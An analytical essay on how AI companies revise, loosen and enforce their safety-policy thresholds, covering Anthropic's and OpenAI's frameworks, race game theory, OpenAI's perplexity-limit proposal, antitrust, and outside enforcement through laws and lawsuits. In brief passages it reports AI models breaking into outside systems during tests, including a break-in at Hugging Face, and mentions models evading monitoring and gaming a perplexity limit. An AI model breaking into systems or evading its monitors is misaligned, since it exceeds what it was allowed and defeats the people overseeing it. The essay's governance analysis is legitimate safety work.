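The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz preferred an open retreat to a quiet change just before a launch. Both still thought Anthropic should lose some trust, because a company's promises aren't useful if it can break them without consequence whenever it has a good reason.

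In 2023 a critic complained that Anthropic's policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote it, Hubinger maintained that he had been right, since he had claimed only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. But he said people should now put less faith in such policies, because their success had depended on governments turning them into law.

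Hubinger was right about the text. But the critic wanted to know when Anthropic would actually stop, and that depended as much on the rule for amending the policy as on its thresholds. If the people who would have to pause can also rewrite the conditions for pausing, the company has announced a plan, even if it calls it a commitment. The policy had always allowed revision, but employees who called it binding should have mentioned how easy it was to revise.

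Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, were rather negative at first but became more favourable. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use its escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the danger of its own models. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they preferred. They had never thought a pause likely, but they worried that other companies would weaken their policies without adding anything in return. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

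Eadicicco reported that nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at real cost, and it is too early to tell whether this pause qualifies. It applies to releases, and the chief executive, Amodei, still opposes a halt to development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He presented the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation he was proposing. This fits Karnofsky's view that a company may slow down when it thinks it should, but is unlikely to do so because of an old promise. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also end it without amending anything.

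### Telling learning from drift

A company that never revised its thresholds would be stuck with its first guesses, so revision alone is not evidence of drift. Four tests can help distinguish justified revision from drift.

A company that changes a threshold should be able to name something it has learned since it set the threshold, and this new evidence should concern the danger and not just the inconvenience of the rule. A change just before a launch that the old rule might have delayed deserves more suspicion than one in a quiet period.

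The direction of the changes also matters. If a company's first thresholds were as likely to be too lax as too strict, corrections should go both ways, and five in a row would all loosen the thresholds only once in 32 times. This test is weaker if the company deliberately began with strict thresholds, as it may have done if it knew little about the risks. Each change should also have been agreed to by somebody who understands the evidence and gains nothing from the change.

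Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025 does badly on these tests. The company argued for the change but cited no discovery, and it could have made the same argument when it rewrote the policy seven months earlier. The change came eight days before the launch it affected, and nothing in the revision was stricter. The board approved it in consultation with the trust, but the public doesn't know what the trustees thought. The change may still have been correct, since someone who wants to misuse a model can more easily trick its filters than recruit an employee to steal it. But outsiders have to take the company's word for that, because a company that was simply running out of time would have acted the same way.

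Version 3.0 is a more mixed case, because only some of the evidence behind it was new. Anthropic had learned from two years of testing that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected, and its biology trial had failed to settle the matter. Anthropic also claimed that the highest security level was out of reach, but RAND had published that conclusion in May 2024, before Anthropic adopted version 2.0. Karnofsky himself wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. All of this evidence showed that the policy was harder to carry out than the company had thought, not that the models were less dangerous.

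Anthropic made the change before it reached the higher levels, which counts in its favour. But on 10 February it had written that it was struggling to rule out having reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, and two weeks later it removed that threshold. The rewrite removed duties to act and added duties that were mostly to report. Williams and Freund, who gained nothing from the change, came to support it on balance, but the change did not require their agreement.

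Version 3.0 therefore looks more like the result of learning than the security footnote does, even though it gave up far more. But the lesson was about what one company could achieve alone, so a reader who cares mainly about the level of risk has reason to be less reassured by it.

Anthropic has written a test of this kind into its own policy. It publishes safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. In April 2026, after meeting its goal of launching a set of security research projects, it replaced that goal with more detailed goals for those projects. But the promise covers only the roadmap. If it had covered the whole policy, version 3.0 of the policy would have been harder to justify, because one reason for the new version was that the old requirements were out of reach.

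A company can also fail to tighten its rules after a bad surprise. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 2 December, it still listed the early July version of its policy as current. It had responded in other ways, including by pausing releases, but had not yet added any of these measures to the policy.

### Making a threshold harder to rewrite

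A notice period prevents a group from changing a threshold in time for a launch it is already considering. If Anthropic had needed to give 90 days' notice, the security footnote of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August. The company would have had to protect Opus 4 from the additional insiders, delay the launch, or admit that it was falling short of its own standard. It could also have proposed the change in February, when the launch was less pressing and outsiders would have had time to object.

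The notice period has to be longer than the time between a worrying test result and the planned launch, or a group could respond to the result by amending the threshold before the launch. It should apply only to loosening, so that stricter rules can take effect at once, which works against the ratchet. A company might get round the delay by giving notice of many relaxations in advance and holding them in reserve, so a proposal should lapse if the board doesn't adopt it soon after the period ends.

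Requiring a supermajority can protect a threshold when the group's membership changes. In the earlier example of seven people with a limit of 4, two bolder members replaced the two most cautious, and five of the seven would then vote to raise the limit to 5. If raising it required six votes, the limit would stay at 4. The protection lasts only as long as at least two members are willing to object, and it is weak if one executive chooses all seven.

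The rule that requires the supermajority also needs protection. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. In December 2021, Congress created a one-time exception that let the Senate raise the debt ceiling by simple majority. In 2025, the Republicans put another increase into a budget bill exempt from the 60-vote requirement, and it passed 51 to 50 with the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

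Outside consent is stronger because the people who want the change can't grant it to themselves. Businesses already accept this when they borrow money. A company that is about to break a condition of a loan has to ask its lenders, whose interests differ from its own, for a waiver. They often agree, but they may charge a fee or demand stricter terms elsewhere.

At Anthropic, the obvious body to hold a veto over any loosening of the policy is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board currently only has to consult the trust on changes, and giving it a veto would be a simple amendment. This would not be a complete safeguard, because the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Many of them own shares, so they would gain from a change that brought a launch forward.

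These amendment rules help little if they cover only the main text. Anthropic narrowed its security standard through a footnote, and its Responsible Scaling Officer can make "judgment calls on policy interpretation". Amendment rules therefore also need to cover definitions, tests and official interpretations. Otherwise, making a threshold harder to change openly makes it more tempting to change its meaning while keeping the wording.

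## Exceptions for competitors and thresholds shared between companies

Even a developer that can't easily rewrite its threshold has to decide what to do if a rival crosses the same threshold and carries on. If the rival's model already gives novices the help that the developer is withholding, the delay protects few people, and the developer still loses customers and revenue. Whether the developer should keep to its threshold depends partly on how the two companies' choices affect each other.

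### Two kinds of race

Suppose companies A and B each have a dangerous model. Each company can either hold its model back until safeguards work or race ahead. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does best by holding back if B holds back too, and by racing if B races. The companies may therefore end up racing even though both would prefer not to. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should hold back if *p* is above 2/3. A public threshold can help simply by making A more confident that B will hold back. If B publishes one and A's estimate of *p* rises from 50% to 80%, A's best choice changes from racing to holding back.

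Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 points, perhaps because the first company to launch keeps its customers.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now better for each company whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring A that B will hold back doesn't help, because it makes A more confident of getting 5 points by racing.

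A public threshold can still help if crossing it harms the company enough. If any company that crosses its threshold loses more than 1 point through lawsuits, resignations or lost trust, racing alone is worth less than 4, and the game becomes like the first one. If it loses more than 2 points, holding back is best even against a rival that races.

A clear line also makes cheating easier to spot, which matters if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company holds back until the other races, then races in every round after that. If δ is the weight a company gives the next round relative to this one, holding back is worth 4/(1 − δ) and racing now is worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so holding back is better if δ is above 1/3. This reasoning fails if a single round could decide the race, for example because the winner's models then design their own successors.

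Executives' statements don't show which game their companies are in. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. But in both tables each company gains if its rival holds back, so each has a reason to praise restraint whatever it plans to do itself. A delay that hurts the company, such as OpenAI's pause that month, is better evidence.

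### What the clauses allow

An escape clause lets a developer depart from its threshold under conditions it set in advance. The clause protects a company from being the only one to hold back in the first game, while in the second a rival learns from it that racing will end the other company's restraint. In 2024, before he joined Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky advised developers to include such clauses in their commitments. The wording of the clause determines how much restraint remains.

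Section 7.1.7 of version 2 of Anthropic's policy applied if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic could then lower its own required safeguards, because it would add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

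The current policy no longer commits Anthropic to pause and instead has an appendix on competitors. The appendix applies mainly to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay such a model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it promises to delay its own until it matches or exceeds their safety.

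These promises don't cover what is probably the most important situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive. Anthropic stated in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, so the appendix may already be relevant. But Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that its rivals are far behind or strong evidence that they are safe, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not commit to it.

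OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, but sets four conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. If OpenAI can't find out what a rival is doing, its original requirements stand, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay lapse in the same situation.

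Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It didn't specify how many developers, how similar the safeguards had to be, or what evidence would show that developers had adopted them.

A loose standard of evidence can end cooperation by accident. Suppose both companies always hold back, but in each round each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has raced. If one such mistake ends the arrangement, its chance of surviving ten rounds is only 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. OpenAI's requirement to confirm a breach therefore protects both sides, although a company that waits for proof may fall behind a rival that is cheating.

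### How drift passes between companies

Comparing risks with a rival's can also restart the drift that a fixed threshold was meant to stop. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each allows itself 5% more risk than the most recent model on the market. Each step is small, but by the time the first company releases its next model, the accepted risk has grown by about 28% (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). A company that looked only at its competitors would miss this increase, which it could see by comparing the new model with its own last one.

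Arguments about marginal risk have a further problem when dangers overlap. If two companies each sell a model that could help a terrorist make the same weapon, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, since the terrorist would use the other. Yet the danger would disappear if both companies withdrew their models.

OpenAI counts rivals' models as part of the "baseline risk" when it judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. Its promise to stay more protective than the other developer prevents it from becoming the least protective, but it could still lower its safeguards as that developer lowers its own. If safeguards were scored out of 100 and the rival scored 60, OpenAI could go from 90 to 61. If the rival then fell to 40, OpenAI could go to 41. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would prevent this if OpenAI measured risk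 from a fixed starting point, but not if it measured from the previous adjustment each time.

When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, its report must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. This makes drift between companies visible, but the risk could still rise from one candid report to the next.

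One of Anthropic's commitments works in the opposite direction. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. If several developers made the same commitment, a cheap improvement at one would spread to the others.

### Handing over the lead

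Anthropic's main argument against keeping to a threshold when competitors do not is that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development. On this view, a careful developer that stopped could make the world less safe, because it would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Whether waiting is safer than going ahead depends on how likely it is to lose the lead and how dangerous the rival would be, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 3% chance of disaster. Waiting for safeguards would reduce the chance to 1% if the company kept its lead, but the chance would be 5% if a less careful rival took the lead. If the probability of losing the lead is *q*, waiting carries an average risk of 1 + 4*q* per cent, so it is safer as long as *q* is below 50%. If the rival's risk were 9%, waiting would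 be safer only if *q* were below 25%. If the rival's risk were also 3%, waiting would be safer unless it was certain to lose the lead.

A developer that invokes a competitor exception should be able to show that its rival's safeguards are worse, preferably through an outside comparison, and that the delay is long enough for it to lose the lead. It should also have some evidence of how rivals respond to a pause, since they might speed up or might pause too. The developer's record also matters, because being ahead helps safety only if the developer uses some of that lead to take more care.

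Public evidence on these points is thin. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", although it considers it likely enough to prepare for. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a large financial interest in believing the argument, though this doesn't refute it. Mowshowitz worried that pointing to more reckless rivals would become a nearly universal excuse for going ahead. A little evidence also suggests that restraint can spread. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

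### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

If all developers adopted the same absolute limit, none could justify crossing it by comparing itself with the others. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such limits. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can become relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

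Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its log-perplexity is −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*. A lower score means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

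*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be. He proposed that developers commit not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading the reasoning they write out.

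The proposal is not yet a working threshold. Pachocki's range is a forecast of when new abilities will appear, and neither he nor Altman and Brockman set a first limit. The proposal also has no criterion for deciding when there are "enough safeguards". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the post also left out who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

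Defining the limit relative to people adds another difficulty. If "human abilities" include what people can do with AI, each new model will raise the baseline for the next. A limit on perplexity avoids this problem, but perplexity doesn't measure what a model can do.

### Replies from Anthropic and critics

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own pretraining scores. But he objected that such scores don't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he compared four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result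 than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found a similar gap over time. OpenAI's pretraining scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have barely constrained most of the company's progress in that period.

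Kaplan's second objection was that developers could make the score worse without making the model much weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the extreme example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns every real Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle with subtler ones, such as a change in what the model learns to predict.

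A limit could also change what companies work on. Kaplan expected developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought carried a greater risk that models would act against people's intentions. Anthropic had evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments had contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reported that Anthropic also worried that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues warned that such unused discoveries could leak to other companies, or produce a sudden jump in capability once the limit was relaxed.

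Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 100, but one divides it into 125 tokens and the other into 200. Their scores per token are 0.80 and 0.50, so the second would seem much closer to the limit. Measuring per word would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues thought that a third party could easily create a shared test set.

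They still supported the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would slow development and developers could improve the standard later. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused discoveries. Alongside perplexity, Kaplan wanted to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of the danger but bring back the ambiguous judgements that perplexity was meant to avoid. A sensible compromise would be to use a perplexity threshold as a warning level at which a developer must stop until the other tests are complete.

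### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement between developers on a shared threshold might be illegal. US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like a cartel. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

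According to Constantin, Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety. Constantin pointed out that in Europe there was nobody to ask for one. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

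Critics also doubted the motive for the request. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Developers could benefit from a slowdown even if it did nothing for safety, because they could spend less on keeping up with one another. A waiver limited to sharing test results and setting safety limits, with public records and no discussion of prices or customers, would make it harder for them to benefit in this way.

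Without a waiver, each developer can adopt the same limit independently. Kaplan described Pachocki's idea this way, with developers using the measure "individually" and each committing not to cross the limit. The law generally treats a decision a company makes alone more leniently than an agreement, and a published number could become a Schelling point that others adopt without negotiating. Independent adoption may be enough in the first game, where each company needs only to believe that the other will hold back. In the second game, the companies would need penalties for cheating, and an agreement among competitors to punish one another would be even harder to defend in court.

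## Enforcement from outside the deciding group

If a government or another outsider imposes the penalties, competitors don't have to agree to punish one another. Outside enforcement also means a company doesn't have to rely on the deciding group to punish itself for crossing its own threshold, which the group is unlikely to do.

### Savers and smokers

Randomised trials show that some people will give up something to have a promise enforced, and that enforcement can change what they do. In the trial described in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), a rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that stayed locked until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, and 202 clients (28.4%) opened it. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the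 people offered the account than in the control group, though this came to only about $8 each. The bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area, but required documents as proof. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) evaluates a harsher contract that the same bank later offered smokers. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test. If they failed, the bank gave their money to charity. Only 11% of the smokers signed, and they deposited about a fifth of a month's income on average. People offered the contract were about 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass at six months. They were 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass a surprise test at twelve months, when they had no money at stake. That is a large improvement, because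 only about 9% to 15% of the control group had quit by then. But 66% of those who signed failed to quit.

The deposits can't explain the whole effect. In the largest wave of the trial, 49 of the 515 people offered the contract signed it, and about nine of them passed the twelve-month test. Even if the contract caused all nine to quit, it would have raised the group's pass rate by less than 2 percentage points, but the group's rate was 3 points higher than the control group's. The rest of the difference came from people who turned the contract down, or from chance. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may itself have encouraged some people to quit.

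Companies rarely meet the conditions of these trials. The bank held the money, and a test strip gave a result within 15 minutes, whereas a biology trial can leave experts divided. In the trials, the same person made the promise, decided whether to keep it and paid for breaking it. In a company, new executives may break a promise their predecessors made, and the shareholders pay the fine. The smokers who signed were also more likely to expect to quit within six months (74%, compared with 48% of those who declined). Similarly, a developer that accepts strict enforcement may already have been more cautious than others.

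### The European Union's 3% limit

The European Union's limit on budget deficits is a closer comparison, because the member states wrote the limit and judge one another's compliance. A country's deficit should not exceed 3% of its gross domestic product (GDP). The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends action against countries that exceed the limit, and the Council, made up of national ministers, decides whether to take it. The procedure has several stages and can end in a fine. In 1997, the Stability and Growth Pact added deadlines to prevent delays.

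By November 2003, France and Germany were both over the limit. The Commission wanted ministers to threaten them with penalties unless they cut their deficits by at least 0.8% of GDP in 2004 and got below 3% by 2005, according to Mondaq. On 25 November the proposals failed to win the required majority. The ministers instead put both procedures on hold and relied on the two governments' promises. Neither country could vote on penalties against itself, but each could vote on the other's case.

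The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' conclusions (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004) because the Council could not depart from rules it had set for itself or change its earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. But the court also held that a failed vote was not a decision, so nobody could challenge it. The court could stop the ministers from rewriting the procedure but not make them punish anyone. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that on fines "it is the council that has the last word".

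In 2005 the EU rewrote its budget rules to take more account of recessions. The change was reasonable, since the old rule could force a government to cut spending in a downturn, but it came only after two of the largest members had broken the rule. A 2011 reform reversed the voting on fines for euro countries, so that a fine the Commission recommends now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it. Yet in 2016, after Spain and Portugal had missed their targets, the Commission itself recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed.

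The 2003 vote suggests that enforcement weakens when those who enforce a rule are also subject to it. The 2016 decision shows that there are other causes, because the Commission has no national deficit of its own to defend. Fining a government for borrowing too much makes its deficit worse, so even an independent enforcer may be reluctant to do it.

The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares countries' budgets with the EU's four main fiscal rules, ignoring legal exceptions. From 1998 to 2021, countries complied in just over half of cases. Compliance ranged from two-thirds or more in countries such as Sweden and Denmark to a third or less in Italy and France. Since 2011, the EU has treated countries as broadly compliant with two of the rules if they miss by no more than 0.5% of GDP in a year. The average shortfall then moved towards 0.5%, so governments seem to have treated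 the tolerance as part of the limit. Compliance was about 20 points higher in countries that had independent budget watchdogs before 2011 than in the others, although governments that care about deficits may also be more willing to set up a watchdog.

Another reform, in 2024, put more weight on a spending limit for each country. Agence Europe's *Quote from Brussels* (2024) reported that in October of that year the European Fiscal Board criticised the Commission for being late to open procedures against seven countries. Eleven of the 27 members exceeded the 3% deficit limit in 2025, according to Statement's *Most EU Countries Breach Deficit and Debt Rules* (2026). These figures don't show that the limit failed completely, because deficits might have been larger without it.

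### Laws and promises on AI

An outside enforcer can set a threshold itself, hold a company to its own threshold, or only require the company to disclose information. None of the main laws and agreements on advanced AI sets a capability level at which every developer must stop.

| | What it requires | Heaviest penalty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
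| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's law | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Safety teams and outside auditors | None in law | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

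The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must describe their thresholds in their frameworks, but the state doesn't choose the thresholds. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalty. Lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier draft required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not.

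The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is less than 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company under these duties, whereas the smokers in the Philippines risked about six days' income. If a six-week delay would cost that company 1% of its annual revenue, or $5 million, it would save money by launching without the delay, even if it were certain to pay that fine. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so the total could be higher, and a public lawsuit might do more damage than the fine.

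A company can probably avoid the penalty lawfully by amending its framework before it launches a model. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 doesn't require advance notice or anyone's approval, and the new version can be weaker than the old one. Anthropic's change to its security footnote, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, would probably have satisfied these rules. But an amendment can't excuse an earlier breach, and the law forbids materially misleading statements about compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

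Reinterpreting a framework can be even easier. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with High cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI was therefore clarifying the rule as it released a model the rule was supposed to govern.

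OpenAI promises to halt development at Critical in its Preparedness Framework, but its official framework under SB 53 is a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework. That document describes almost the same level of hacking ability, but there OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds sufficient safeguards. If OpenAI broke its promise to halt, California might struggle to prove a breach of the framework that the law enforces. A court could still read the two frameworks together, since OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices.

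### The case against OpenAI

California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its own developer also counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

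In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued the company anyway, serving a subpoena at the end of September and suing in November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. The suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026) and of being a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance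 is a much older doctrine, and it doesn't depend on whether a company followed its own framework. A developer that has carefully amended its thresholds could therefore still face a nuisance claim, but it can't know in advance what a court would count as a nuisance.

### New York, Brussels and the White House

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The bill New York's legislature first passed would have gone further by banning the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's approach.

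The EU's AI Act is harder for a developer to escape by amending its own framework. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they define their own levels of acceptable risk. But the law requires them to assess and reduce risk, and the Commission can find that a developer has failed to do this even if it followed its latest framework. The fines are also large enough to affect a company's decisions. If breaking the rules would gain a company 1% of its turnover and the fine would be 3%, complying is in its financial interest if it thinks the chance of a fine is above one in three. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

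The White House accord of September 2026 relies on the companies' cooperation. Duball calls it a self-regulatory framework in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work before those standards exist.

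### Trustees, directors and auditors

Lawsuits take months or years, so a launch that is days away can usually be stopped only by someone closer to the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust receives regular briefings and can elect a majority of the company's board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they are more independent of the people they judge than the EU's finance ministers were. But the trust normally learns of decisions about a model's risks only after they are made, so it might have to respond to a breach by replacing directors after the launch.

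In October 2025, California's attorney general announced that he had secured safety concessions from OpenAI in exchange for accepting its restructuring (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). The terms let OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee require more safeguards or halt a release. However, nearly all the directors of OpenAI's foundation also sat on the board of its business at the time, so most of the people who could stop a launch were also responsible for the company's commercial success. The committee sees material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to veto them.

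Auditors and other outside reviewers can reveal a breach but usually can't punish it. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, so a developer can comply by disclosing that none were involved. An auditor also has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits chooses, pays and can replace it. The White House accord could reduce this problem if someone other than the audited company had to approve the auditors, as Anthropic's trust does for the company's outside reviewers.

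### Staff who report a breach

Employees may be the first to know that a company has skipped a test or ignored a result. SB 53 protects certain staff who report violations to the attorney general, including a company's breach of its own framework. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report monthly and normally share reports with directors every quarter. In 2026, Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might breach its policy. This could help when the policy's wording is unclear, because an employee can raise a doubt without accusing anyone.

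The law's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group and that lawmakers removed contractors. An engineer who works on making a model faster and learns that colleagues cut short its biology trial would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report suspected lawbreaking. If the company had already amended its framework to allow the shorter trial, the engineer might have no violation to report.
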